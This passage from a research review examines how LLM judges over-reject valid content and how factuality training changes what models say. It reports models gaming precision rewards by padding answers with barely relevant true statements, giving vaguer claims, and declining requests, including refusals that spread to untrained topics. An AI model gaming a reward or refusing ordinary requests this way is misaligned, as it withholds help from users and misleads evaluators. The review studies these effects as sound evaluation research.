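| Gemini Flash-Lite | Machine learning | 17.86 | 7.53 | 9.02 |

GPT-5.4 marked the computer-vision exam 4.45 points too low under the neutral prompt, so a lenient prompt brought it closer to the human graders. On the machine-learning exam, the lenient prompt made it mark 7.94 points too high. Among the 17 open-weight models, the strict prompt helped none on the computer-vision exam but seven on the machine-learning exam, where most had been too generous. The more generous a model was under the neutral prompt, the more the strict prompt tended to help it (a correlation of −0.73 between its neutral bias and the change in its error).

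A shift in criterion would produce this pattern, because a stricter threshold helps a grader that was too lenient and hurts one that was already too strict. An instructor who tried the strict prompt only on the machine-learning exam could easily have mistaken the effect of a stricter threshold for better judgement.

Some models gave every submission zero, so their scores no longer separated strong work from weak. Others gave zero to work they had identified as deserving some marks. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions with a zero came with a written rationale that itemised partial credit.

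The study does not establish whether students lost marks for valid extra material. It compares exam totals, which exclude bonus questions, and nobody labelled correct material in the students' answers that went beyond the rubric. The rule about deviating from the rubric could apply to a sound method that the rubric's author hadn't thought of, but a lower total doesn't show how often that happened.

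Training on real marks made the models much less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open-weight models on about 3,900 human-graded examples from the two exams. Afterwards the models agreed with the pair of human graders at least as well as another human grader would, and the harsh prompts changed their average error by at most 0.32 points. Graded examples show a model how strictly human graders mark, much as labelled texts helped the models in Laubrock's study.

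### Asking a judge to explain and repair faults

A prompt can also encourage fault-finding without mentioning strictness. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked models whether a piece of code met a written requirement. The models could not run the code and had no tests. The more than 700 tasks came from three collections of programming problems, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had one correct program and one with a bug, so Jin and Chen could count how often models rejected correct code and accepted buggy code on the same tasks. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B.

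Each model was tested with three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, and another also asked for a brief explanation. The most detailed asked for a verdict, then an explanation of what was wrong if the verdict was no, and then corrected code.

The models often rejected correct programs and made more misjudgements when the prompt required explanations and corrections. Jin and Chen conclude that detailed prompts can bias a model toward finding faults that don't exist. This conflicts with the usual advice that asking for reasons makes a model more careful.

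The fullest prompt asks for the verdict first, so a model that follows it has written nothing beforehand that could lead it to answer no, and the request itself must have had the effect. A prompt that sets out two further steps for faulty code, and none for correct code, may suggest that faults are likely, much as a stated percentage of AI texts did in Laubrock's experiment. A judge that has to list every unsupported claim in an answer could react in the same way.

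But the shift may not be only in the judge's criterion. Jin and Chen warn that a reviewer can reject many correct programs and still accept many buggy ones, which suggests that it also has trouble telling them apart. Some of the models are also well behind current ones. Jin and Chen note that models may infer constraints that the requirement doesn't contain, or treat stylistic good practice as required. The test doesn't separate programs that do something valid beyond the requirement from programs that only meet it.

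To catch false rejections, the study tries a filter that runs both the original program and the reviewer's fixed version against tests. If the original passes, the reviewer's complaint is easy to dismiss. Most factual claims in an answer can't be tested in a comparable way.

### Longer accounts of checking

*Beyond Accuracy* holds the judge's instructions constant and changes the information that accompanies the answer. Five models oversaw an assistant that recommended restaurants. In one task, a user wants an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and good service. The overseer sees four candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and the assistant's choice, which it must accept or reject. The choice either meets every criterion or violates exactly one, in which case the excerpts always include a review that reveals the violation.

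The researchers varied the assistant's account of how it had reached its choice, which they call a *procedural trace*. Each recommendation had either no trace, a concise four-step summary, a detailed walk through each criterion, or a longer trace that added a claim to have double-checked a particular criterion. That claim was false when the choice violated the criterion. With 19 tasks, two choices per task, four kinds of trace, two ways of labelling the evidence and three repetitions, the five models gave 4,551 usable verdicts.

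In this experiment, such traces made overseers more suspicious, although the worry is that they make overseers gullible. The table shows the combined results for all five models when the reviews omitted the restaurants' names.

| Trace | Correct choices rejected | Flawed choices rejected | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 50% | 99% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
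| Detailed | 60% | 100% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with double-checking claim | 60% | 100% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

From no trace to the longest trace, the share of correct choices rejected rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax-M2.5, and from 37% to 58% for Gemma 3 27B. It rose much less for two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Rejections levelled off between the detailed trace and the longer one, so length alone doesn't explain the rise. A detailed trace contains more claims to check, and an overseer that tries to confirm each one has more chances to fail. A judge faces the same problem with an answer that contains many true additions.

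The paper concludes that the whole loss of accuracy comes from the criterion. The pooled figures fit that reading, but the planted errors were so easy to find that d' is hard to measure. When given no trace, the overseers missed about four of 285 flawed choices, and with a detailed trace they missed none. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the published rates and criteria imply that d' fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. But the model was already rejecting practically every flawed choice, so its hit rate could not rise as it grew stricter, and the extra false alarms therefore show up in d' as lost sensitivity. Subtler errors would be needed to distinguish a stricter criterion from a real loss of sensitivity.

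When the overseer saw a detailed trace instead of none, it caught 1.4 more of every hundred flawed choices but wrongly rejected 21 more of every hundred correct ones. If correct and flawed choices are equally common, providing the trace is worthwhile only when a missed error does at least about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. A user could not have screened out the mistakes by asking the overseer how sure it was. Qwen3-Next-80B reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a choice and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

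In half the trials, each review was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described but was otherwise unchanged. The label let the overseer connect a complaint about prices to a particular restaurant. With the longest trace, labelling cut false rejections from 96% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 75% to 54% for MiniMax-M2.5, and from 58% to 30% for Gemma. Even with labels, longer traces still raised false rejections in these three models. Gemma, for example, rejected 5% of correct choices with no trace and 30% with the longest one.

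To find out why overseers rejected correct choices, the researchers had two language models classify all 934 stated reasons. The models agreed closely with each other and reasonably well with two people who classified 103 of the reasons. The ranges below give both models' counts.

| Stated reason for rejecting a correct choice | Unlabelled reviews (592 rejections) | Labelled reviews (342 rejections) |
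|---|---|---|
| Could not tell which restaurant a review described | 60–61% | 0% |
| No review affirmatively confirmed that a criterion was met | 10–11% | 48–52% |
| Cited evidence against the choice | 29% | 46–48% |
| Other | 0–1% | 2–4% |

Rejections for lack of confirmation rose from about 60 to about 170, while rejections that cited contrary evidence stayed at roughly 160 to 170. Both appear to grow in the middle two rows because the percentages are of different totals. The labels eliminated some 360 complaints about unidentifiable reviews, but in roughly 110 cases the overseers seem to have objected instead that nothing proved the choice was right.

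That objection is the closest match in these experiments to over-caution about valid but unverified information. The restaurant met every criterion, but the overseer rejected it because no review confirmed this. With labelled reviews, this happened in about 15% of the verdicts on correct choices. For MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B, it also happened more often as the trace grew longer.

The figure warrants caution because a model's stated reason may not be its real one and all 19 tasks concern restaurants. The prompt also told overseers that the assistant was sometimes wrong and instructed them to verify claims against the evidence before deciding, which is a mild form of the instruction to put correctness first. Every overseer received this instruction, so the experiment can't show how many rejections it caused.

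### An instruction to be conservative

Most of the studies so far suggest that strict instructions can do harm, but a judge that accepts answers too readily may need them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested judges that were given an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, but no reference answer. When a persuasive explanation accompanied the proposed answer, the judges accepted more answers, both right and wrong. To counter this, the researchers added one sentence to the prompt: "Be conservative in accepting the candidate answer as correct."

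They report that the sentence raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% and the acceptance of right answers by 11%. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't establish that the sentence improved both. The 25% compares the new prompt with the ordinary prompt when an explanation is present, while the 11% compares the new prompt with judges that saw no explanation.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
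|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| Explanation, ordinary prompt | 24.4% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Explanation, conservative prompt | 30.4% | 14.3% | 85.7% |

The explanations had raised acceptance of right answers from 77.5% to 88.7%, and adding the conservative sentence lowered it to 85.7%. Compared with the explanations alone, the sentence led the judge to reject 6 more of every hundred wrong answers and 3 more of every hundred right ones. If right answers are more than twice as common as wrong ones, the sentence causes more mistakes than it prevents. With 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, the judge would reject an average of 2.7 more right answers and 0.6 more wrong ones.

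Using the formulas from the previous section, these averages give a d' of 0.52 under the ordinary prompt and 0.55 under the conservative one, which is practically no change. The criterion falls from 0.95 to 0.79, so the judges became stricter. It was about 0.50 without explanations, so the conservative prompt undid roughly a third of the explanations' effect on the criterion. Cai and colleagues repeated the test with step-by-step reasoning in place of persuasive explanations and found a d' of 0.59 under both prompts.

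Two of the ten judges account for nearly all of the extra rejections of right answers. Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate rose from 26% to 49% for wrong answers and from 10% to 25% for right ones, while its discrimination (d') stayed at 0.64. Gemma 3 4B changed almost as much. On average, the other eight rejected about 2 percentage points more of the wrong answers and hardly any more of the right ones. That could be a slight improvement in discrimination, but it is small enough that chance could explain it. The judges only had to decide whether the proposed answer was right, so these results don't show how they treat extra claims in an answer.

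Of the wording changes, the conservative sentence most clearly made the criterion stricter without improving discrimination. The exam graders' changes between lenient and strict prompts mostly look the same, except in the models that stopped discriminating at all. The traces in *Beyond Accuracy* probably had this effect too, though there is doubt about d'. The "Strict" persona and the requests for explanations and fixes seem to have increased over-rejection, but the evidence doesn't separate the two causes. The labels on the restaurant reviews and the training on human marks are the best candidates for better discrimination, and both gave the judge information it had lacked. The labels reduced false rejections while the overseers still caught nearly every error.

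## Experiments that change what the judge can check against

Whether a judge rejects a true claim depends on how strict it is and on the evidence it has to check the claim against. Researchers can measure the effect of the evidence by changing it while keeping the judge's instructions the same. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho did this on seven public datasets, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

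### A reference summary in place of the article

One of the datasets, FRANK, contains summaries of news articles, with each sentence labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the article. The judge looked for errors in 310 summaries under four conditions. The results cover 320 sentences with errors and 312 faithful ones.

| Shown with the summary | Errors flagged | Faithful sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy | d' | c |
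|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 | 0.6 | −1.3 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The paper doesn't give d' and c, but they and the 95% can be calculated from its published rates. Without the article, this judge's balanced accuracy was little better than the 0.5 it would get by flagging every sentence. Giving it a correct reference summary written by a person didn't help. The share of faithful sentences it flagged rose from 80% to 85%, which could be chance.

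This is probably because a reference is only one of many acceptable summaries. Suppose an article about a warehouse fire gives the cause, the number of people injured and the length of a road closure. A reference summary might mention only the cause and the injuries, while another, equally faithful summary mentions the road closure. A judge that has only the reference can't verify the sentence about the closure, so it flags the sentence even though it is valid.

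This can't explain most of the flags, because the judge flagged nearly as many faithful sentences when it had no reference. Showing the judge the reference and the article together gives clearer evidence. It then had the text that supported the faithful sentences, yet it flagged 70% of them, compared with 31% when it had the article alone. Adding the reference undid 82% of the article's gain in precision, which is the share of the judge's flags that were justified. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the right passage in an article, but they did not test this. Two repeat runs gave almost the same scores, but they used the same judge and dataset.

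Giving the judge the article improved its ability to tell faithful sentences from unfaithful ones (d') and also made its criterion more lenient, although its instructions had not changed. If d' alone had risen, the judge would still have flagged about 66% of the faithful sentences. Much of the over-rejection on this dataset therefore came from a strict criterion, which was strict because the article was missing. The absolute rates are probably inflated, because the researchers ran the judge three times and counted a sentence as flagged if any run flagged it.

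Giving the judge the source documents also helped on 1,100 claims from eleven fact-checking datasets, where the share of supported claims it flagged fell from 43% to 15%. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for missing documents. The best of three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.587 without the documents, while the worst reached 0.775 with them. The gain was much smaller on some other tasks, such as checking summaries of long documents, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.689 to 0.700.

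The judge made more false complaints with an irrelevant source than with no source at all. The test used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved passages. For each error-free answer, the judge made an average of 7.5 false complaints with the right source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with the source that belonged to a different answer.

Counts of false complaints can be too high if the labels miss real errors. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges checked answers against source passages, but the labels recorded only whether each answer had adopted a particular planted falsehood. Reviewers examined 25 apparent false alarms and found that none were actually false. In 22 of them, the judge had caught a different, real error. FRANK is less prone to this problem because it has a label for every sentence.

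### Stating what counts as an error

Stating the requirements precisely also reduced over-rejection. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues tested every combination of showing the judge the question, the source and a list of requirements that the answer had to meet. The list removed an average of 3.6 false complaints per error-free answer. The 32-percentage-point gain in real errors found came from showing the source. The list did not reduce the share of real errors found when the judge also had the source. Without the source, it made the judge miss about 11 points more of them, so some of the drop in false complaints there was due to leniency.

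A similar effect appeared on tasks with explicit constraints, such as a word limit. The judge flagged 55% of satisfied constraints when asked whether a response was good, but 41% when asked whether it met every constraint.

False complaints do more damage when a writer acts on them. In another experiment, two models revised 1,080 of their own responses using the judge's reports, and a program checked the results. The responses initially met 84% of their constraints. They met 70% after feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, 88% after feedback from a judge that had, and 87% when the models were simply told to revise. The revisions made without the judge seeing the instructions broke 331 constraints that the responses had met, and the judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those.

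Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions in advance and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the numerical threshold they had set, though 50 went in the predicted direction. The predictions about reference summaries were among the 32. The breakdown of what the source and the list each contributed is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose it after a broader prediction had failed.

### Questions with one right answer

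References work much better when a question has only one right answer. On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers from HaluEval, another of the datasets, the same judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 with only the question and the answer. This rose to 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant facts and to 0.919 with the reference answer. Given the reference answer, the judge flagged only 4.4% of the right answers, partly because a right answer repeats the reference and leaves little to verify. This would not be true of an answer with extra information.

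Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found a similar benefit on harder questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 corrected questions on mathematics and reasoning. Experts then marked 1,200 responses from six models, failing any that contained an error. The study measures agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

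Every judge agreed better with the experts when it had a human-written reference. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, agreement (kappa) was 0.69 with that reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Without a reference, judges agreed well with the experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. On questions GPT-4o could not answer, its kappa for choosing the better of two responses fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference. But kappa combines over-rejection and over-acceptance, so these figures don't show which one a reference mainly prevented.

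Other work suggests that giving the judge a reference answer often prevents over-acceptance. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to credit wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding one changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgements. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also reports that 12 judges rated generously without a reference, giving scores bunched near the top of the scale.

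These results seem to contradict FRANK, where a judge with nothing to check against flagged 80% of faithful sentences. The difference may be that the FRANK judge had to look for errors from a list of types, while the generous judges gave an overall rating or verdict. A judge without evidence can't tell true claims from false ones very well, so the form of the request may largely determine whether it is too strict or too lenient. None of these studies tested that directly.

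Judges can also reject correct answers to factual questions when the reference leaves those answers out. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong but human annotators found factually correct. Judges given only the references scored them between 0.29 and 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them between 0.65 and 0.78. In a larger set of 624 answers, judging by the references was too strict in 66 cases and too lenient in 5, and most of the strict errors occurred where the references were incomplete. This is some of the most direct evidence that judges mark down correct content because they can't confirm it, though it concerns whole answers and not additions to an answer.

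Missing references don't explain every wrongly rejected answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the automatic grader rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected were consistent with the facts but less specific than they could have been, so it was penalising too little detail rather than too much.

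### The judge's own beliefs

A judge can also over-reject because of what it learned in training. On HaluEval, the judge flagged 54% of right answers when it saw the question and the answer, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. With the source knowledge, it flagged 15%. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that hiding the question would make the judge worse. They suggest that the judge used the question to form its own answer, then compared the given answer with it. The prompts with and without the question also differed in wording, so the question may not be the only cause.

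*Judging Against the Reference* provides stronger evidence that beliefs can override a reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against the reference provided. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for instance, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann or with someone who wasn't a footballer. Answers that matched the new reference should have passed, but the judges often rejected them.

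With randomly chosen replacements on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the problem is much smaller in at least one newer model. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement was the wrong answer the judge had given to the question. The judges could evidently follow the grading procedure, but failed to when the replacement conflicted with their own answers.

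Instructions only partly helped. For GPT-4o on the same science questions, a more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss of accuracy from 49 to 34 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the loss to 66 points, but reduced it from 22 to 18 when the replacements were plausible.

A judge that overrides a false reference fails to follow instructions, but its verdict can still be factually right. A judge that relies on its own knowledge can accept the added claim that Elizabeth Hartman was nominated for an Academy Award, even though the reference contains only "Selina D'Arcy". If that knowledge is wrong about the nomination, it will reject the claim. The experiment used false references and no added claims, so it doesn't show which outcome is more common.

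### Records with gaps

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what judges do when their evidence is incomplete. They used the Internet Engineering Task Force's technical standards, in which newer documents often replace older ones. Each answer cited one document, and the judge had to decide whether that document was still in force on a given date. They gave the judge the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents, without the sentences that stated the replacement. In some conditions, they also gave it a line from a record of replacements.

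A correct record reduced both kinds of error. The judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 citations of replaced documents and rarely flagged valid citations of older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". In another version, they added a warning that the record was incomplete.

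| Judge | Replaced documents caught (of 24): no record | Record with gaps | Gaps and warning | Valid citations flagged (of 48): no record | Record with gaps | Gaps and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

When given the record with gaps, the judges missed errors that they could detect from the texts alone. With the warning, every judge except Gemma caught most of these errors again, but false alarms also returned. With only 24 cases, the recovery was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5 but not for Claude.

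Shah and colleagues interpret this as a return to judging from the texts, not as better use of the record, since the record was right about all the valid citations. But the judges could not know that, because an "in force" entry looks the same whether it is correct or results from a deletion. The warning did not tell them which entries were wrong, so it was reasonable to trust all "in force" entries less, though this led to some extra false alarms.

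The judges here took the absence of a recorded replacement as a sign that the document was still valid. Even with the accurate wording "no replacement recorded", Gemini caught only 6 of the 24 replaced documents. Missing information had the opposite effect on FRANK, where the judge seems to have taken a fact's absence from the reference summary as a sign that the fact was wrong. In both cases the judge treated an incomplete text as complete, and whether this caused over-acceptance or over-rejection depended on what the text listed.

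### Partial marks for unsupported detail

A judge can give partial marks when it can't confirm a detail. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-score rubric to grade answers to questions about patients' hospital discharge notes. The judge has access to the notes and uses the reference answer only as guidance.

Suppose the notes say that a patient received vancomycin, and the question asks which antibiotic the patient was given:

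- **2 points:** "Vancomycin", or "vancomycin" with a dose that the notes confirm.
- **1 point:** "Vancomycin, given in the morning", when the notes don't mention the time of day.
- **0 points:** a different antibiotic, or "vancomycin" with an invented diagnosis.

The rubric therefore penalises a minor unsupported detail less than a contradiction or an invented claim that could affect treatment. It is stricter than the prompt in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025), which, like the SimpleQA template, penalises an addition only if it contradicts the reference.

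The middle score limits the harm from over-caution but doesn't remove it, because an answer loses the same mark for a true detail from outside the notes as for a harmless invention. An answer also scores 1 if it omits something the question asked for or if supported additions blur its focus. The average scores Kim and colleagues publish for 23 models therefore can't show how often a model lost marks for true statements that the notes didn't confirm.

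## Experiments that train models for factual correctness

Training for factual correctness can teach a language model to leave extra information out of its answers before any judge sees them. Developers often train for correctness with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes many answers, a program gives each one a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

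To compute a typical factuality reward, a language model splits an answer into short factual claims, a search engine or encyclopedia supplies evidence on each one, and a model checks whether the evidence supports the claim. The reward is the share of claims that are supported, called *factual precision*. Unlike all-or-nothing grading, this reward doesn't fail a long answer for one false claim.

But a model can still raise its precision by saying less if it is more certain of some claims than others. Suppose a writer could make twenty claims about an actress. Five are 98% likely to be true, five are 90% likely and ten are 60% likely.

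| Claims included | Expected true claims | Expected false claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surest 5 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 98% |
| Surest 10 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 94% |
| All 20 | 15.4 | 4.6 | 77% |

A reward for precision alone favours the five-claim answer, even though it contains less than a third of the full answer's true claims. Dropping the ten least certain claims removes, on average, four false claims and six true ones. The writer in the earlier examples had no incentive to leave claims out, because all its claims were equally reliable. So the problem depends on whether the claims that real models add to a longer answer are less reliable than the claims in a shorter one.

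### Precision and answer length

Longer responses are at least slightly less accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

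If the number of claims is proportional to length, about 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words of a 500-word biography are accurate. Cutting those words would raise precision by four points, but it would remove eight or nine true claims for every false one.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. One was that early errors lead to later ones, so they put false facts into the first sentence of a biography, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had the model continue. The later sentences were about as accurate as they were without the false facts. Another was that models lose accuracy as the preceding text gets longer, but a section on a person's career stayed about 92.5% accurate whether 100 or 400 words came before it.

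The third explanation was that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. When it wrote 400 words on one part of a person's life, precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points lower than when it split them between two parts. This fits the example above, in which a writer that has to say more must use claims it is less sure of.

Measured precision also depends on which sources the checker uses. FActScore, a widely used checking method, compares each biography with a single Wikipedia page. One biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentioned that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. That is true, but FActScore counted the claim as unsupported because Flaherty's page doesn't mention it. On 786 claims, FActScore agreed only 70% of the time with people who had full internet access, while a method that also searched Google agreed 89% of the time. A model trained on the single-page reward would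 lose reward for correctly naming the film's director.

### Rewards for detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, to reason before answering and to get its facts right. They tested the trained models on six sets of questions that call for long answers, and checked the facts with VeriScore, which looks for evidence through Google Search. GPT-4o also compared each new answer with the original model's answer. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the new answer, so 50% means no overall preference.

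The researchers began with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate chosen examples. The original model wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers kept the most precise one. This training raised precision by 10.9 points but cut the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5, a loss of over 25%. Such a loss is expected from the example above, because the most precise of ten answers will often be short.

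Next they added *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The better answer in each pair was more precise, and the two differed in length by at most about 10%, so the model couldn't simply learn to write shorter answers. The gain in precision grew to 22.8 points and the number of supported claims recovered to 25.7, but the win rate fell to 37.8%.

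In place of DPO, they then tried reinforcement learning with a reward of three terms:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first term is nearly the precision. The second term rewards detail. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance, respectively. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

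The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero but slightly favours longer answers. A single true claim scores 0.5 on the first term, while ten score 0.91. In the example above, the five-claim answer would score 0.82, the ten-claim 0.85 and the twenty-claim 0.73, so the shortest answer no longer scores highest.

The relevance term is meant to discourage supported claims that don't help anyone. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment replied that he is an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

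The table shows averages over the six question sets. Every reinforcement learning run started from the fine-tuned model.

| Training | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning | – | – | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | – | – | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
| Reward for precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
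| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and relevance, but not detail, gave the highest win rate, 54.4%. The resulting model still made 23% more supported claims than the original. Adding a small reward for detail increased supported claims by another 13% and lowered the win rate by 2.6 points. With ten times that weight on detail, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not.

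In this experiment, rewarding precision alone did not make the model say less. The model made more supported claims and fewer than half as many unsupported ones. But its win rate fell to 43.5%, and adding the detail reward without the relevance reward lowered it to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the model had filled its answers with general statements that were true but barely relevant to the question.

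The count of supported claims measures valid detail, but it leaves out true claims that the search failed to support and includes padding along with useful details. On Factory-Hard, the set with the hardest questions, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, yet the win rate was only 47.1%, the lowest of the six sets. On LongFact, supported claims hardly changed, from 36.8 to 37.2, and the win rate was the highest at 65.2%.

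The win rate measures overall preference, so it can rise while accuracy falls. Chen and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, with its non-reasoning counterpart. QwQ-32B's precision was 13 points lower, but GPT-4o preferred its longer lists of claims in 68% of comparisons. The study had no human raters, so it doesn't show whether readers would find the trained model's extra claims useful.

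A reward can also favour particular details. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an untrained model answer each question eight times. They checked its claims against Wikipedia and put the most important confirmed ones on a checklist. Part of the reward is the share of the checklist that an answer covers. An answer with five correct claims can cover at most five facts on a sixteen-fact checklist, and unrelated facts earn nothing from this part of the reward. The researchers report that rewards based on FActScore consistently traded coverage for precision, while their own reward achieved the best balance of the two.

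Their reward also includes a small model that scores how likely each claim is to be true. They trained it on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted and left out those with too little evidence either way. Its training data therefore didn't label claims false just because nothing confirmed them, whereas a reward based on supported claims in effect treats unconfirmed claims as false.

### Training on filtered text

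*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) shows more directly how much of a gain in precision can come from saying less. The researchers fine-tuned three small models from 2023 and 2024 on biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, many of which the models had written themselves. They first removed doubtful claims from these texts.

One filter kept the claims that a Wikipedia article supported. Another used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and predicts whether a claim is true. As a control, a third filter kept the same number of claims at random. If a filter removed every claim in a text, the researchers replaced the text with a refusal, such as an apology for not knowing much about the person.

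The table gives the results for biographies written by Mistral 7B, one of the models, after it was trained on its own writing. The number of supported claims is approximate because it is the product of the two columns before it.

| Filter | Claims per answer | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.1 | 29.6% | 18.7 | 1% |
| Random | 12.5 | 53.4% | 6.7 | 29% |
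| Wikipedia | 11.2 | 69.5% | 7.8 | 28% |
| Probe | 10.5 | 76.6% | 8.0 | 29% |

The probe filter raised precision by 47 points, while the random filter, which did not target errors, raised it by 24. About half of the probe filter's improvement therefore came from shorter answers and more refusals. For another model, Llama 2, the random filter's improvement was about a third of the probe filter's.

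The probe-filtered model made fewer than half as many supported claims per answer as the original, and it gave no answer to 29% of requests. Some of this loss of detail comes from the experiment's design. To compare the filters fairly, the researchers cut all versions of a training text to the length of the shortest, so every model learned to be brief.

The probe filter worked better than the Wikipedia filter even though its training texts were less accurate. Only about 86% of the claims it kept for Mistral's biographies had support in Wikipedia. One reason may be that it favoured vague claims, which are harder to get wrong. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, only the probe filter kept the claim "Raumer published books", and only the Wikipedia filter kept the claim that he became a professor at the University of Halle. A model can therefore raise the share of its claims that are correct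 by being less specific, and counting its claims won't reveal the lost detail.

The researchers therefore asked two people to rate the level of detail in 100 biographies by the probe-filtered Mistral model, without considering whether they were true. A score of 0 meant a refusal or nothing of substance, 1 meant a vague answer and 2 meant a solid answer with many details. The average was 0.95, or 1.15 without the 17 refusals. Both raters scored 71% of the other 83 biographies at 1 or higher, and 37% at 2. One that scored 0 read, in full, "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence." The researchers concluded that the answers were vaguer than the original model's but not empty. They did not report ratings for the original model, so the size of the difference is unknown.

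Caution can also spread to subjects outside the training. After training on plot summaries with the probe filter, Mistral declined 45% of requests for biographies. However, the version trained on biographies declined no medical requests.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* acknowledges that a true claim counts as unsupported if the Wikipedia article doesn't contain it. Some of the detail that disappeared was probably true, but the figures don't measure how much.

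### Overall helpfulness and specific answers

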